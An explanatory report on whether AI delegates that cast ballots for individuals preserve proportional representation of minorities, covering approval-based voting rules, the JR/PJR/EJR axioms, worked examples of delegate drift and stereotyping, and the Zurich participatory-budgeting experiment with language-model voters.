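# Do AI Delegates Preserve Proportional Representation of Minority Preferences?

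## Proportional representation in group decisions, and what an AI delegate does

Proportional representation is the principle that a group's share of a collective decision should grow with the group's size. Parliaments apply it when they allocate seats to parties in proportion to their votes. It also applies when people choose several things together, such as committee members or the projects a city will fund. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, provides exact tests of whether an outcome meets the principle.

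An AI delegate is an AI system that casts a ballot, or argues in a discussion, on behalf of one person. In most current designs, a large language model receives a description of the person, called a persona, reads the options and answers as that person would. Tests of proportional representation can show that an outcome is fair to the ballots a voting rule received, but not that those ballots were accurate. It therefore helps to distinguish people's true ballots, the ones they would cast themselves, from the ballots their delegates cast.

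### What people propose AI delegates for

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of AI delegates through "e-democracy" in 2005 and "deliberationware" in 2007 to the "augmented democracy" of 2019, in which a digital twin takes part in politics on each citizen's behalf. Software of the time could not support a serious trial of any of these schemes. Language models made such trials feasible, and proposals now exist for several kinds of decision.

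AI delegates could help people vote on ballot measures. Voters in places such as California face dozens of measures at a time, and few people can study each one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a personal system that learns a voter's views, infers their position on a new measure when past behaviour makes it clear, and asks them when it does not. The excerpt treats advice as the nearer prospect and voting by AI proxy as far more speculative. It also describes a still more distant possibility, a legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote. It argues that poorer and less motivated groups vote less often, and that equal access to a proxy could make voting easier for them. But even if every member of a minority votes, the group can still win nothing under some voting rules, as the worked example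 below shows.

Shareholder voting is a second use for AI delegates, and perhaps an easier one, since proxies already cast most of these votes. Fund managers vote the shares that small investors hold through funds, usually without knowing what those investors want. Some managers now let investors choose a voting policy from a menu, but *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2% of eligible investors opted in to a pilot by the fund company Vanguard. The paper proposes that a language model estimate the probability πᵢ that each investor i would support a given proposal. The fund weights each estimate by vᵢ, the investor's share of the fund's money, and adds them up to get Σ vᵢπᵢ. It can then split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority. The second option would erase the minority's say however good the estimates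 were. Fulay and colleagues warn that the estimates may be less accurate for some groups than for others. They also suggest that a representative might one day vote as the investor would with more time and knowledge, which could differ from how the investor would actually vote.

Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* mentions reports that the bank JPMorgan is replacing its human proxy advisers with an AI system, Proxy IQ, to vote $7 trillion of client assets. The bank has disclosed little about the design, so it is unclear whether Proxy IQ will follow individual clients' wishes.

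Other proposals use AI delegates to stand in for people who are absent. *Habermolt* (2026) defines an AI representative as a persistent agent that starts from a person's views and takes part when the person cannot. Anthis and colleagues note that researchers have tested agents that attend workplace meetings for absent colleagues. Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which projects a public budget pays for, is also a natural candidate for AI delegates because the lists of projects are long and the details dull. The effect of AI ballots on proportional outcomes is easiest to examine in this setting, and later sections discuss experiments from Zurich and Aarau.

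### Delegates, aids and advisers

AI can also be used in a group decision as a deliberation aid instead of a delegate. An aid summarises, selects or drafts for a group whose members still speak for themselves. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) makes the same distinction and observes that earlier work mostly used AI as an assistant, such as a chat agent that guides a group, a facilitator, or a tool that writes up points of consensus.

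Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI should remain an aid that translates, summarises and moderates, while people keep making the judgements. They say the benefits of deliberation, such as changed minds and a duty to justify oneself to others, come only to people who take part. An aid can summarise thousands of comments, but a person still has to write each one when the process needs it. Anthis and colleagues see delegates as a way around that limit.

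A delegate's error changes one person's ballot or one voice in a discussion, whereas an aid that leaves a minority's view out of a summary changes what everybody reads. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority viewpoints.

News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Ballot Bots* (2026) reported in October that some Americans were using chatbots to help decide whom to vote for. These chatbots are not delegates, because the voters still fill in their own ballots and can ignore the advice. However, a voter who copies a chatbot's recommendations line by line almost has one.

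This literature leaves open whether any binding public vote accepts a ballot cast by an AI system. The proposals describe hypothetical elections. The Fulcrum describes a fictional one in which AI agents cast about a third of the votes and a losing candidate goes to court. The fictional state responds that no federal law bans AI agents from elections and that proxy voting was fairly common in colonial America. Real state law can be more restrictive. Probate Stars, a law blog, quotes an Arizona statute under which no power of attorney or other proxy is valid for voting another person's ballot. The statute does not mention AI and applies only in Arizona, but on its face it would leave little room for an AI delegate there.

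### Ballots and rules

Most of the theory below assumes approval ballots, on which voters mark every option they support, with no ranking and no limit on the number of marks. Hundreds of cities now use some version of participatory budgeting, in which the options are projects with known costs and the winning projects together must fit the budget.

The most common way to pick the winners is the greedy rule. It funds the project with the most approvals, then the next most popular one that still fits, until the money runs out. Kraiczy, Robinson and Elkind (2025) point out in *Streamlining Equal Shares* that under this rule, if 51% of voters support enough projects to use up the budget, they control all of the money and the other 49% control none.

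The Method of Equal Shares divides the budget b equally among the n voters, giving each b/n to spend only on projects they approve. For each unfunded project, the rule finds the smallest payment ρ that lets its supporters cover the cost if each pays ρ, or all the money they have left if that is less. It funds the project with the lowest ρ, charges its supporters, and repeats until no remaining project has supporters who can afford it. A popular project costs each supporter little and so is funded early, but its supporters then have less to spend on other projects. Aarau and Winterthur in Switzerland, Świecie and Wieliczka in Poland, and Assen in the Netherlands have used the method.

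Equal shares often leaves money unspent because voters cannot pool what they have left to fund anything else, and both cities and residents dislike this. The usual remedy is to rerun the method with a larger, virtual budget, raising every voter's share by one unit of currency at a time until the winners use up the real budget or exceed it. If they exceed it, the last affordable outcome stands. In one real election that Kraiczy and colleagues examined, however, this procedure stopped after spending less than 15% of the budget, although a further increase would have led to an affordable outcome that spent 60%.

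The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén devised Phragmén's rule in the late 19th century. The rule treats each winning option as one unit of load, which its supporters share. At each step, it adds the option that keeps the heaviest load on any voter as small as possible. This favours voters who have got little so far.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 voters have a budget of 50,000 and six possible projects that cost 10,000 each. Seventy-five voters approve projects A1 to A5, and the other 25 approve only project D. For now, we assume these ballots reflect the voters' true preferences.

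Each A project has 75 approvals and D has 25, so the greedy rule funds A1 to A5 and spends the whole 50,000. The quarter of voters who approved D get nothing, although a quarter of the budget would have paid for D with 2,500 left over.

Under equal shares, every voter starts with 500. An A project costs each of its 75 supporters 10,000/75, or about 133.33, while D costs each of its 25 supporters 400. The A projects are cheaper per supporter, so the rule funds A1, A2 and A3 first, which costs each A voter 400 in total. The A voters then have 100 each, or 7,500 together, which is too little for a fourth project. The D voters still have 500 each, or 12,500 together, which is enough to fund D.

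The method has funded four projects for 40,000, leaving 10,000 unspent. The usual remedy is to raise every voter's share. Once the share reaches 533.33, the A voters can pay for four projects, since 4 × 133.33 = 533.33. The process then ends with A1 to A4 and D funded, for a total of exactly 50,000. Spending the leftover 10,000 by the greedy rule would have given the same result, because A4 is more popular than any other project that could still be funded.

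Phragmén's rule also selects A1 to A4 and D. Three A projects put a load of 3/75 = 0.04 on each A voter, and D puts 1/25 = 0.04 on each D voter, so D ties with the third A project. A fourth A project would raise each A voter's load to about 0.053, so D is chosen before it. Compared with the greedy outcome, D, the only project the minority wanted, replaces one of the majority's projects.

### What the axioms require

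An axiom, in this field, is a condition that a voting rule has to meet for every possible set of ballots. The axioms of proportionality rest on two ideas, agreement and size. A cohesive group is a set of voters who all support at least one common option. The quota is the number of voters that entitles such a group to an option. When the group elects k winners of equal weight, the quota is n/k. When projects have costs, it is n × cost/budget, because a group may claim a set of projects whose share of the budget is no larger than the group's share of the population. In the example the quota is 100 × 10,000/50,000 = 20. (Many papers, among them the survey *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), call a group cohesive only if it is large enough as well.)

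Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, introduced the basic axiom and its extended form. Write Aᵢ for the set of options voter i approves, W for the set of winners and ℓ for any whole number from 1 to k. Then:

- Justified representation (JR): for every group S with |S| ≥ n/k whose members all approve some common option, at least one member i has |Aᵢ ∩ W| ≥ 1. In words, a cohesive group of quota size cannot go away with no member supporting any winner.
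- Proportional justified representation (PJR): for every group S with |S| ≥ ℓ·n/k whose members all approve the same ℓ options, W contains at least ℓ options that somebody in S approves. A group of twice the quota that agrees on two options gets two winners, though different members may support different ones.
- Extended justified representation (EJR): for the same groups, at least one member i has |Aᵢ ∩ W| ≥ ℓ. Some single member of that larger group must support two winners.

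EJR implies PJR, which implies JR, and both EJR and PJR reduce to JR when ℓ = 1. *An Adaptive and Verifiably Proportional Method for Participatory Budgeting* (2023) states EJR for projects with costs. If every member of S approves all projects in a set T, and |S|/n ≥ cost(T)/b, then some member of S must approve at least |T| of the winning projects. Generative social choice uses another variant for slates of written statements.

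In the worked example, the 25 D voters exceed the quota of 20, so JR entitles them to D, the only project they support. The greedy outcome therefore violates JR. The 75 A voters make up 3.75 quotas, so EJR entitles them to three projects; four would require 80 voters. The leftover money pays for the fourth A project.

*Phragmén's Voting Methods and Justified Representation* (Brill, Janson and colleagues, 2021) gives a small election that shows how the axioms differ. Eight voters elect four winners, so the quota is two. Voters 1 to 4 approve only a, b, c and d respectively. Voters 5 to 8 also approve a, b, c and d respectively, but all four approve e and f as well. These last four voters make up two quotas and agree on two options. If a, b, c and d win, every voter supports exactly one winner, which satisfies JR. PJR also holds, because the last four voters support four winners between them.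 EJR fails, because none of those four supports two winners. Many people would call this outcome fair because nobody is left out, so a violation of EJR is not always evidence of neglect.

EJR's guarantee covers only one member of the group, which can look weak, but an outcome that satisfies it always exists. Aziz and colleagues also considered requiring that every member of a large enough cohesive group support a winner. For some sets of ballots, no outcome can meet this requirement, even at ℓ = 1.

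They also proved that choosing the options with the most approvals, which is what the greedy rule does when all costs are equal, can violate JR whenever there are three or more winners. Proportional Approval Voting, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, satisfies EJR. It gives a voter who supports j winners a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j and selects the set of winners with the highest total. Finding that set is too slow for large elections. Phragmén's rule is fast. Brill and colleagues proved that it satisfies PJR, but they constructed an election with 24 voters and 12 seats in which it violates EJR. Equal shares is fast and satisfies EJR.

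| Rule, with approval ballots and equal costs | JR | PJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule (three or more winners) | no | no | no |
| Phragmén's rule | yes | yes | no |
| Method of Equal Shares | yes | yes | yes |
| Proportional Approval Voting | yes | yes | yes |

Equal shares satisfies EJR when projects differ in cost, provided that voters can only approve or not approve each project. When voters can say how much they value each project, the guarantee is slightly weaker. Neoh and Teh (2026), in *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, describe it as EJR "up to one project", which means that some member of the group reaches the level of satisfaction the group is owed, or would pass it with one more project from the group's list. Baharav, de Raaij and Totschnig (2026), in *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities*,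 study a stronger axiom, full justified representation, which covers groups whose members agree on a package of projects without all valuing the same ones.

Anyone with the ballots can check a finished election for JR. When all options have equal costs, the check is to count, for each losing option, the supporters who approve no winner. JR fails exactly when one of these counts reaches the quota. No comparably fast test is known for checking whether an arbitrary outcome satisfies EJR, and Aziz and colleagues proved that the problem is computationally hard. In practice, it is easier to adopt a rule that is proven to satisfy EJR than to audit results afterwards.

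### What the axioms leave out

The axioms identify minorities by how people vote, not by shared ethnicity, age or disability. Aziz (2018) explains in *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* that approval voting does not assume that groups exist in advance, and any set of voters counts as a group if their ballots overlap. The 25 supporters of D may have nothing else in common. Conversely, suppose that 40 of 100 voters are under thirty and spread their support over eight projects, with five voters backing each. None of those projects comes near the quota of 20, so the axioms do not guarantee young people any representation as a group.

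Political theorists use the term *descriptive* or "mirror" representation, which *Diverse Representation via Computational Participatory Elections* (2022) discusses, for whether the people elected resemble the electorate in traits such as gender, age or place of residence. A proportional rule can help demographic groups in practice. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) scored how well winning projects served particular beneficiaries. The score for disabled people was 28.3% under the greedy rule and 61.9% under equal shares, and the score for young people rose from 33% to 65.5%. Equal shares had replaced a few large projects with several cheaper ones. This pattern held in the elections studied, but no axiom guarantees it in future ones.

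Groups below the quota have no claim either. If only 15 voters approved D and 85 approved the A projects, the 15 would hold 7,500 between them under equal shares, too little to fund D. The leftover money would go to a fifth A project, and Phragmén's rule would fund the same five. The threshold varies slightly between rules. Brill and colleagues show that Phragmén's rule protects any cohesive group of more than n/(k+1) voters, which means 17 in the example rather than 20. A smaller group may still win something, but only by luck or because others share its tastes.

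A group that reaches the quota may still get less than it expects. Suppose 80 voters approve A1 to A5 and 20 approve D, and one of those 20 also approves A1. The greedy rule funds all five A projects. This satisfies JR, because one of the 20 supports a winner and the remaining 19 are too few to have a claim of their own. JR is a weak requirement, which is a reason to also count how many voters an outcome leaves with no project they approve.

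### Homogenization

AI outputs made for different people tend to be more alike than the people are, which is called homogenization. It is the most obvious way delegates might deprive minorities of representation. A delegate with little information about its voter may fall back on the model default, the answer the model gives when it has no information about the person it represents. If the default favours the A projects, some of the 25 supporters of D will have delegates that do not approve D, and if fewer than 20 approvals remain, the group loses its claim under JR. Homogenization can also make a group appear where there was none. If delegates for voters with scattered tastes all settle on the same small project, their ballots will contain a cohesive group that the true ballots did not. Who gains and who loses depends on which approvals the delegates drop or add and on how close each group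 was to the quota beforehand, so the average similarity of the delegates' ballots is a poor guide.

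## How delegates' errors can break a guarantee that the voting rule keeps

A voting rule that satisfies JR or EJR does so only for the ballots it receives, so the winners can satisfy the axiom on delegates' ballots but violate it on voters' true ballots. An auditor who has only the delegates' ballots cannot detect the violation and would need at least a sample of true ballots to look for it.

Social choice theorists already knew a version of this problem from strategic voting. *Representing the Insincere* (Lee, 2018) distinguishes voters' true approvals from the ballots they report, and notes that the known guarantees of proportional rules assume sincere ballots. It constructs a rule under which at least one equilibrium, a stable set of possibly insincere ballots, satisfies PJR on the true preferences. It also proves that no deterministic rule that treats all voters alike can ensure this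 in every equilibrium. Strategic voters misreport to get more of what they want, so information such as pre-election polls could lead them to an equilibrium that satisfies PJR. Polls would not correct a delegate's mistakes, because those mistakes are not strategic.

*Shortlisting* (Elkind, Han and Xia, 2026) generalises the requirement. It studies decisions in which a few people, or an AI system, shorten a long list of options before everyone votes on the rest. For any axiom X, its condition "X-recovery" requires the final decision to satisfy X on people's full preferences over all the original options. In the paper's example, two options will win, and four voters have the first choices A, B, C and D respectively but all rank E second. A shortlist of A, B, C and D includes every voter's first choice, but it leaves out E, which is in every pair that meets a demanding standard of proportionality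 called the core. Applied to delegates, X-recovery requires the outcome to satisfy X on the true ballots.

### The example with drifting delegates

In the earlier example, 75 voters want projects A1 to A5, 25 want only D, and the quota is 20. Suppose 8 of the 25 minority delegates have too little information about their voters and default to the model's usual ballot, which here is the majority's. The voting rule then receives 83 ballots for the A projects and 17 for D.

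Under equal shares, the 17 remaining D ballots control 8,500, which is less than the 10,000 that D costs. The rule funds four A projects and leaves 10,000 unspent, which goes to A5 if the city spends it by the greedy rule. EJR holds on the ballots cast, because the 83 A ballots make up 4.15 quotas and entitle their group to four projects, while the 17 D ballots are too few to entitle theirs to any. On the true ballots, 25 people support none of the funded projects, so the outcome violates even JR.

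The outcome in this case depends on how the city spends leftover money. If it raises every voter's share instead, D wins because it becomes affordable at a share of about 588, while A5 needs about 602. Phragmén's rule also selects D, because its threshold is slightly below the quota. If a ninth delegate drifts, D loses to A5 under all of these procedures. Only a group with 20 ballots can rely on JR, whichever rule the city uses.

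### How much drift a group can survive

Suppose a group of s voters wants the same option, and a share d of their delegates drifts. The group then has s(1 − d) faithful ballots and keeps its claim as long as s(1 − d) ≥ q, where q is the quota, or equivalently d ≤ 1 − q/s. For the 25 D voters and a quota of 20, the limit is 1 − 20/25, or 20%, so five delegates can drift but not six. A group entitled to ℓ options under EJR keeps that entitlement as long as d ≤ 1 − ℓq/s.

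| Voters who want the option | Share of delegates that can drift | Number of delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0 |
| 22 | 9% | 2 |
| 25 | 20% | 5 |
| 40 | 50% | 20 |
| 75 | 73% | 55 |

A model that is equally accurate for everyone therefore still puts some groups at more risk than others. A group just above the quota can fall below it after only a few errors, while the majority can lose most of its ballots and still have a claim to a first project. If the default is the majority's own ballot, the majority also loses nothing when its delegates fall back on the default.

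JR also has a strict cutoff, so a group one ballot short of the required 20 has no claim. Some guarantees for AI-written statements instead include an error term, so they weaken gradually as the AI's predictions get worse.

A group can lose its claim even when the average drift rate is below the threshold, because chance can push the actual rate above it. If each of the 25 delegates drifts independently with a probability of 10%, the chance that more than five drift is about 3%. At 20%, exactly the threshold, it is 38%, and at 30% it is 81%. Chance matters less in large elections. With 2,500 minority voters, a quota of 2,000 and a drift probability of 10%, the group is almost certain to keep its claim.

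That reassurance depends on independent errors, and delegates that run on the same model may all make the same mistake. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studies this problem in panels of AI systems that vote on questions such as whether a claim is true. The classical guarantees for majority voting assume independent errors, but language models often err on the same cases. In the paper's model, a positive correlation between errors leaves some chance of a wrong decision however large the panel is. The arithmetic is similar for delegates, although they vote on preferences rather than facts. If there is a 10% chance that a shared fault makes all of a group's delegates drift, the group loses its claim 10% of the time, whether it has 25 members or 25,000. Researchers can study the actual rate of drift in a working system on the platform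 Habermolt.

### What faithful delegates guarantee

The guarantee carries over to the true ballots if at least q of a group's delegates are accurate. Let Aᵢ be voter i's true ballot, Bᵢ the ballot i's delegate casts, and W the set of winners. Suppose at least q members of a group truly support a common option c, and their delegates approve c and nothing their voters would reject. Then, for each of these members, Bᵢ contains c, and every option in Bᵢ is also in Aᵢ.

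These q members form a cohesive group on the delegates' ballots, so JR requires at least one of them, say i, to have a winner in Bᵢ. Every option in Bᵢ is also in Aᵢ, so i truly supports that winner, and JR holds for the group on the true ballots. This is true whatever ballots the other delegates cast, including those of the group's remaining members. The same argument works for EJR if the delegates of ℓq members approve the same ℓ options and add no false approvals.

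The guarantee therefore holds if delegates leave out some of a voter's approvals but keep the common option, but it can fail if they add false approvals. Suppose all 25 minority delegates approve D but also approve A1 and A2, which their voters do not want. Under equal shares, A1 and A2 now have 100 supporters each, so each project costs every voter 100. The 25 minority voters have 300 left each, or 7,500 together, which is too little to fund D, although all their delegates approved it. EJR holds on the delegates' ballots because each contains two winners, but neither winner is on the 25 voters' true ballots.

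Representing more than one member of each group leaves a margin for false approvals. *The Degree of (Extended) Justified Representation and Its Optimization* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) defines an outcome's JR degree as the largest number c such that at least c members of every cohesive group of quota size support a winner. Plain JR guarantees a degree of only 1. If the degree on the delegates' ballots is c, a group that still has its q ballots for a common option will have at least one member who truly supports a winner, even if up to c − 1 of those ballots contain false approvals.

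The degree is at most n/k, rounded up, which is 20 in the example. A simple procedure guarantees a degree of at least n/k², which is 4 here, by repeatedly picking the most approved option and setting aside its supporters. Tao and colleagues proved that finding the outcome with the highest degree is computationally hard, even approximately. A high degree does not protect a group that drift has pushed below the quota, because that group no longer appears in the ballots.

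### Drift, symmetric error and stereotyping

The direction of delegates' errors matters as much as their number. One-sided drift among 8 of the minority's 25 delegates (32%) was enough to make the minority lose its only project. If 32% of the delegates on both sides instead cast the other side's ballot, D gets 41 ballots, 17 from the minority's delegates and 24 from the majority's. Equal shares then funds A1, A2 and D, and the leftover money pays for A3 and A4. The true ballots give the same outcome, even though 32 of the 100 delegates voted wrongly. In general, if a group has s of the n voters and delegates on both sides err at rate e, the group's project gets s + e(n − 2s) ballots, which is more than s for any group smaller than half the electorate.

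This result depends on the details of the example. The majority's 59 ballots now guarantee it two projects instead of three, and it gets four only because there is money left over. More importantly, the minority gains ballots because the example has only two kinds of ballot, so every mistaken majority delegate votes for D. If a mistaken majority delegate were equally likely to cast any of ten wrong ballots, only one of which was for D, the 24 errors would add between two and three ballots for D, bringing the total to about 19, just below the quota. Real budget votes often have dozens of projects, so a minority cannot count on other people's errors to replace its lost ballots.

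Stereotyping within a group can instead overrepresent a minority. Suppose that 25 of the 100 voters live in one district, where 15 want D and the other 10 want the A projects like everyone else. A model that infers preferences from voters' addresses casts all 25 ballots for D. Equal shares then funds D instead of A5, although D's 15 true supporters are below the quota. This violates no axiom on the true ballots, because the 85 people who want the A projects are entitled to four of them and get four.

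The error causes a JR violation if it takes ballots from another minority. Suppose the 10 other residents want a project E, as do 10 people elsewhere in the city, and the remaining 65 voters want the A projects. E has exactly 20 true supporters, and equal shares would fund it on the true ballots. But the delegates cast 25 ballots for D and only 10 for E, so the 15 supporters of D get their project without a claim under JR, while the 20 supporters of E have a claim and get nothing. Homogenization across the whole electorate would have hurt D's supporters, but homogenization within the district helps them and harms E's supporters.

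There is evidence that language models stereotype voters. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the profiles of almost 11,000 respondents to surveys on the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and compared the models' votes with those the respondents reported. For 2020, the models got about 85% of individual votes right and missed the overall Democratic share by 3.1 and 1.4 points. But both overstated the Democratic share among Native American respondents by about 14 points, an estimate based on only 89 people. Claude also understated the Democratic share among men by between 8.5 and 10.6 points in all three elections.

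When Qi and colleagues told Claude only a voter's race, gender or education, it gave the same answer for a given group in all 20 repetitions, so the whole group's votes went to one candidate. Full profiles reduced this stereotyping, but for 2020 the gap between men's and women's votes was still 3.6 times as large as the real one. Asking repeatedly did not help, because Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents. Telling Claude to avoid underrepresenting the voter's racial or ethnic community raised its largest error for a racial group in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Leaving gender out of the profile reduced Claude's largest gender error by 42%, but leaving race out raised the average error across racial groups by about 40% in both models.

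These were choices between two candidates, so the figures do not translate directly into approval ballots. They also show net errors in a group's vote share, which can understate the loss to people who vote against their group's stereotype. If 45% of men had voted Democratic, for example, a shortfall of 10.6 points would mean losing nearly a quarter of their Democratic ballots. A loss of that size would be enough to deprive the D voters in the example of their guaranteed representation. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models predicted majority groups better than minorities and caricatured the groups they simulated. They also cite a study in which more personal information reduced such bias.

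### Choosing winners when approvals are uncertain

A voting system could keep the uncertainty in a delegate's prediction instead of turning it into a definite ballot. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Uncertainty* (Aziz, Kagita et al., 2024) studies how to choose winners from probabilities of approval, and mentions a machine-learning system's confidence as one possible source of those probabilities. One aim is to find the set of winners most likely to satisfy JR.

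For example, suppose that 60 voters certainly approve A1 to A5, while the other 40 certainly reject those projects and each approve D with 45% probability. If every delegate casts the most likely ballot, D gets no approvals, and funding A1 to A5 satisfies JR on the ballots cast. But if the 40 voters' preferences are independent, there is nearly a one-in-three chance that at least 20 of them want D, in which case the outcome violates JR. Funding D instead of A5 would satisfy JR with certainty.

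When ballots are uncertain, a set of winners is rarely certain to satisfy JR. Aziz, Kagita and colleagues prove that if every voter might either approve or reject every option, independently of the rest, no set of winners is certain to satisfy JR unless it includes all the options. They examine four ways of describing uncertainty, and finding the winners most likely to satisfy JR is computationally hard in all four. One of the four lists complete sets of ballots with a probability for each, so it can represent errors that many delegates share. It also makes the probability that given winners satisfy JR easy to calculate. When the input is a separate probability for each voter and option, that calculation is hard in general, and the model assumes that approvals are independent.

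The probabilities also have to be realistic. A model that gives the same answer in 99% of repeated queries, as Claude did in Qi and colleagues' study, will appear almost certain about every voter, including those it gets wrong. Elkind and colleagues argue that because predictions may be wrong, a good shortlisting procedure should do well when they are accurate and still give a reasonable result when they are not.

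### Stable outcomes and represented voters

Researchers have separately studied how easily small changes in the ballots alter the winners. Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2022) prove in *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules* that under Phragmén's rule, a single added approval can replace every winner, for any number of seats. If the rule picks the most approved options instead, one added approval can replace at most one winner.

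The smallest case of their construction has five voters and two seats. The first four voters approve {a1, b1}, {a1, b2}, {a2, b1} and {a2, b2}, the fifth approves nobody, and ties go to a1 and a2. Phragmén's rule elects a1 and a2. If the fifth voter's delegate mistakenly approves b1, the rule elects b1 first, because three voters can now share its load. It then elects b2, whose two supporters carry no load yet. Both winners have changed, but each of the first four voters still approves exactly one winner, so a delegate's error can change the whole outcome without reducing any voter's representation.

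*Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2026) also covers swaps, which move an approval from one option to another within a ballot and so resemble drift more closely. Its counting problems amount to calculating the probability that a given number of random changes alters the result.

Real elections are usually more stable than these worst cases. In *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) added random noise to 460 real participatory budgeting elections. At a noise level of 10%, for instance, they redrew each approval at random with a probability of 10%, while keeping each voter's expected number of approvals the same. With noise of up to 25%, the outcome became more likely than not to change in 77 of the elections under the greedy rule, 151 under Phragmén's rule and 187 under equal shares.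 Even so, more than 95% of the funded projects kept their funding on average under every rule.

These figures count changes in the outcome, not losses of representation, so the greedy rule's apparent advantage doesn't show that it represents minorities better. In the 75/25 example, it funds A1 to A5 whether none or all of the minority's delegates drift, because it passes over D even without drift. The noise that Boehmer and colleagues added also had no systematic direction, unlike drift towards a default.

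The ranking of the rules reverses for other kinds of disturbance. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) had 1,800 participants vote in four experimental budgeting elections. The greedy rule's outcomes depended heavily on ballot format and turnout, whereas the outcomes of equal shares stayed stable even when most people did not vote.

A group can keep its proportional claim when turnout is low, because the quota falls with the number of ballots cast. If 32% of the delegates on each side of the example abstained, D would have 17 of 68 ballots, above the new quota of 13.6. A delegate that lacks information about its voter may therefore do less harm by abstaining than by casting the default, provided that delegates abstain at about the same rate in every group.

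Other results on noise assume that the election has a correct answer. *Evaluating Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting in Terms of Robustness to Noise* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2020) treats each ballot as a noisy estimate of one ideal set of winners and examines which rules find that set when there are enough ballots. Picking the most approved options withstands more kinds of noise than the other well-known rules in the comparison. The least robust is the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which maximises the number of voters who support at least one winner. This approach suits a panel of judges identifying the best candidates, but not a budget vote, where it would treat the 25 ballots for D as mistakes.

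### Faithful ballots and faithful outcomes

The symmetric errors above left the outcome unchanged although almost a third of the ballots were wrong. Whether those delegates represented their voters well depends on how representation is defined. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue for a definition based on outcomes. They consider it "too strong" to require that delegates copy everything people would say, because some differences, such as writing style, do not affect the decision. They also consider this requirement "too weak", because small differences can build up over several rounds of discussion. Under their definition, delegates are equivalent to the people they represent if replacing people with delegates leaves each person's expected payoff from the final outcome unchanged, under every decision procedure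 in a chosen class.

Whether errors by minority delegates are detected can depend on which rules that class contains. If it contained only the greedy rule, all 25 minority delegates in the example could vote for the A projects and still count as perfect representatives, because D would have lost anyway. Adding equal shares to the class would reveal the error.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with records of 1,662 discussions among groups of three to five people in the UK. In each discussion, participants wrote their opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. They trained language models to write the critiques in the participants' place, then had the mediator revise the statement again using the models' critiques. A separate model estimated how far each participant would agree with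 the result. Estimated agreement was about the same with the trained models' critiques as with the participants' own, but significantly worse with critiques from models that had no such training.

In another comparison, a language model judged the new statements against those based on the real critiques. When delegates replaced everyone in the group, statements based on the weakest model's critiques scored 30% below the best achievable result, compared with 13% when a delegate replaced only one person. Jarrett and colleagues think a single replacement probably has a small effect because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. If so, someone with an unusual view might get much the same statement with a good delegate as with a bad one.

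The payoff measure is also an average over the people whom delegates replaced, so small changes for the others can mask a large loss for one person, whereas JR applies to each cohesive group separately. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that their payoffs are a model's estimates and that people's own endorsement is the strongest test of a representative. They intend their delegates for simulations and do not advocate replacing people who are accountable for a decision.

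## The Zurich experiment: language models in place of 180 student voters

To measure how far delegates drift from voters' preferences, researchers need people's own ballots as well as their delegates' ballots. An experiment in Zurich provided both. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, asked 180 students at the city's two major universities how to spend a fictional budget of CHF 60,000 on 24 projects. They adapted most of the projects from a participatory budget that Zurich ran in 2022. There was one project for each combination of district (four in total), category (nature, culture or transport) and cost (CHF 5,000 or CHF 10,000). Students could earn up to CHF 20 extra, depending on how much of the budget went to projects they had chosen, which gave them a reason to vote carefully.

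In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) then gave the same list to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's LLaMA-2 70B, two 2023 models that are much less capable than current ones. Each model cast 180 ballots in every version of the test, to match the number of students.

### Personas and ballot formats

In the basic version, the prompt described the voter only as a university student in Zurich. In the persona version, each ballot stood for one particular student. The persona came from a survey in which the students named the district they felt most connected to, divided 100 points among the three categories, and rated how much district, category and cost mattered to them. The persona listed a category with more than 50 points as a "strong preference" and one with 33 to 50 as a preference, and left out any with fewer than 33.

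One student, for example, gave 60 points to transport, 30 to nature and 10 to culture. The student's persona described someone from the Nord district with a strong preference for transport, who found the district moderately important, the category very important and the cost not important at all. It did not mention nature or culture, which had received 40 of the student's 100 points.

The models voted in four formats: approving any number of projects, choosing exactly five, distributing ten points, and ranking five projects. Choosing five was the baseline because it makes every ballot the same length.

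### How closely the ballots matched

Yang and colleagues compared individual ballots by their Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A is the set of projects on the student's ballot and B is the set on the delegate's. Two ballots of five projects each score 2/8 = 0.25 if they have two projects in common, and 3/7 ≈ 0.43 if they have three.

For the collective result, they ranked the 24 projects by total votes and compared the students' ranking with the models' using Kendall's tau. This is the number of project pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total of 276 pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated ones about 0.

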